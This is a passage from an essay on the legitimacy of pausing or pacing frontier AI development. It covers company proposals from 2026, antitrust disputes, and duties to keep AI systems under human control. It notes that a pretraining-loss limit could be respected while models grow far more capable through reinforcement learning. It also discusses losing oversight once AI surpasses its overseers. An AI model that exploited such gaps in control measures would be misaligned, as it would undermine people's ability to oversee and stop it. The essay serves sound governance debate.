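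The longer a pause lasts and the wider its reach, the more it needs authorization. A company can delay a training run for six weeks without asking anyone. But a regime that inspected data centers worldwide for thirty years would govern people, and under the all-subjected principle those people should have a say in it. Thirty years is also long enough to create an electorate, so the lack of one would become a weaker excuse over time.

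### The pacing proposals of 2026

Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but competition and the pursuit of profit stand in the way. In September 2026 the companies' leaders began to say that they should slow down together.

Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already accept government supervisors in their offices on similar terms. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The other two steps, coordination among companies and then among governments, need partners and probably a change in the law. Altman replied in a post that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the post.

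Both companies went further on November 30. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

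Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and raise each limit only after proving that their safeguards work. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. This is the strongest promise in any of the proposals, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether building a particular system would surrender that control.

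These commitments are worth having, and the delay in training is a concrete step. But they concern how fast to build rather than whether to build. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting, and that society must have a say in how the technology "is used". OpenAI's November post calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Its 2023 proposal was for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds and defaults for AI systems, which also assumes that the systems will exist. None of these statements addresses Lazar and Pascal's question.

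The delays are also too short for a public decision. Evaluators can learn a lot about a model in 14 days, but no country could hold an informed vote in 14 or even 90 days, and a worldwide assembly would need far longer.

### Who would set the pace

The companies would choose the limits themselves, at least at first. Pachocki suggested basing them partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss while making its models much more capable. Choosing the measure is a large part of choosing the limit, and outsiders would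 find that choice hard even to follow.

The companies also have a great deal of money at stake in where the limit falls. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). Constantin notes that companies have nobody to ask for such a waiver in Europe (2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

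The lawsuit is about harm to subscribers, who may pay for a worse product if companies hold back. Subscribers can use antitrust law to complain that the companies are going too slowly, but the clerk in Manila has no comparable way to complain that they are going too fast.

An agreement to slow down needs less authority than an agreement to build, because it exposes outsiders to no new danger. Companies may need legal permission to make one, and regulators should watch for price-fixing, but the companies don't need a mandate from humanity. They would need that mandate if they treated meeting the agreement's terms as permission to proceed, because even at a speed they all agreed was safe, they would be accepting the remaining risk on behalf of everyone else.

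Agreement between governments would carry more weight. But the American and Chinese governments together rule only about 1.75 billion people, or 21 percent of humanity, and most of those people live in China and cannot vote their rulers out. The two governments could stop their own companies by treaty, but they could not legitimately accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the other 79 percent.

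### Duties in the meantime

People who disagree about whether building transformative AI may continue could still agree on how anyone who holds this power should behave. Rost describes a theory that treats governments as trustees for their people. People need not have chosen the trustee, but it must act in their interest, and they must be able to end the arrangement. Under this standard, AI companies and their governments would not need people's consent, but they would need more than good intentions.

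It implies first that they should keep later decisions open. They should not give any AI system authority that people cannot take back, or publish the weights of a model that could do irreparable harm, and they should keep the ability to shut down what they build. Rost doubts that a trusteeship could survive once the trustee was far more capable than the people it served, because those people could no longer judge its performance. The duty to keep decisions open is therefore most urgent before superintelligence exists.

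AI developers should also tell outsiders what risks they are taking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems now do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But Amodei has admitted of the company's existing reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That concern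 is legitimate, but evaluators could address it by showing the full evidence in confidence to representatives of other countries.

Companies that say they would stop if others did should publish the conditions under which they would stop, and let inspectors verify whether their rivals have met them. They should help pay for an assembly or a vote without choosing the members or the questions, and should allow the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Companies have little reason to refuse this if they are confident that people want their products.

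Those who favor a pause have duties as well. They should give it an end date, after which it lapses unless a wider group than before votes to renew it. They should also protect research that could help patients without superintelligence. Aguirre would allow powerful AI tools for medicine and science as long as they did not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. If such tools found some of the cures that people hope for from superintelligence, fewer patients would die while the decision was pending.
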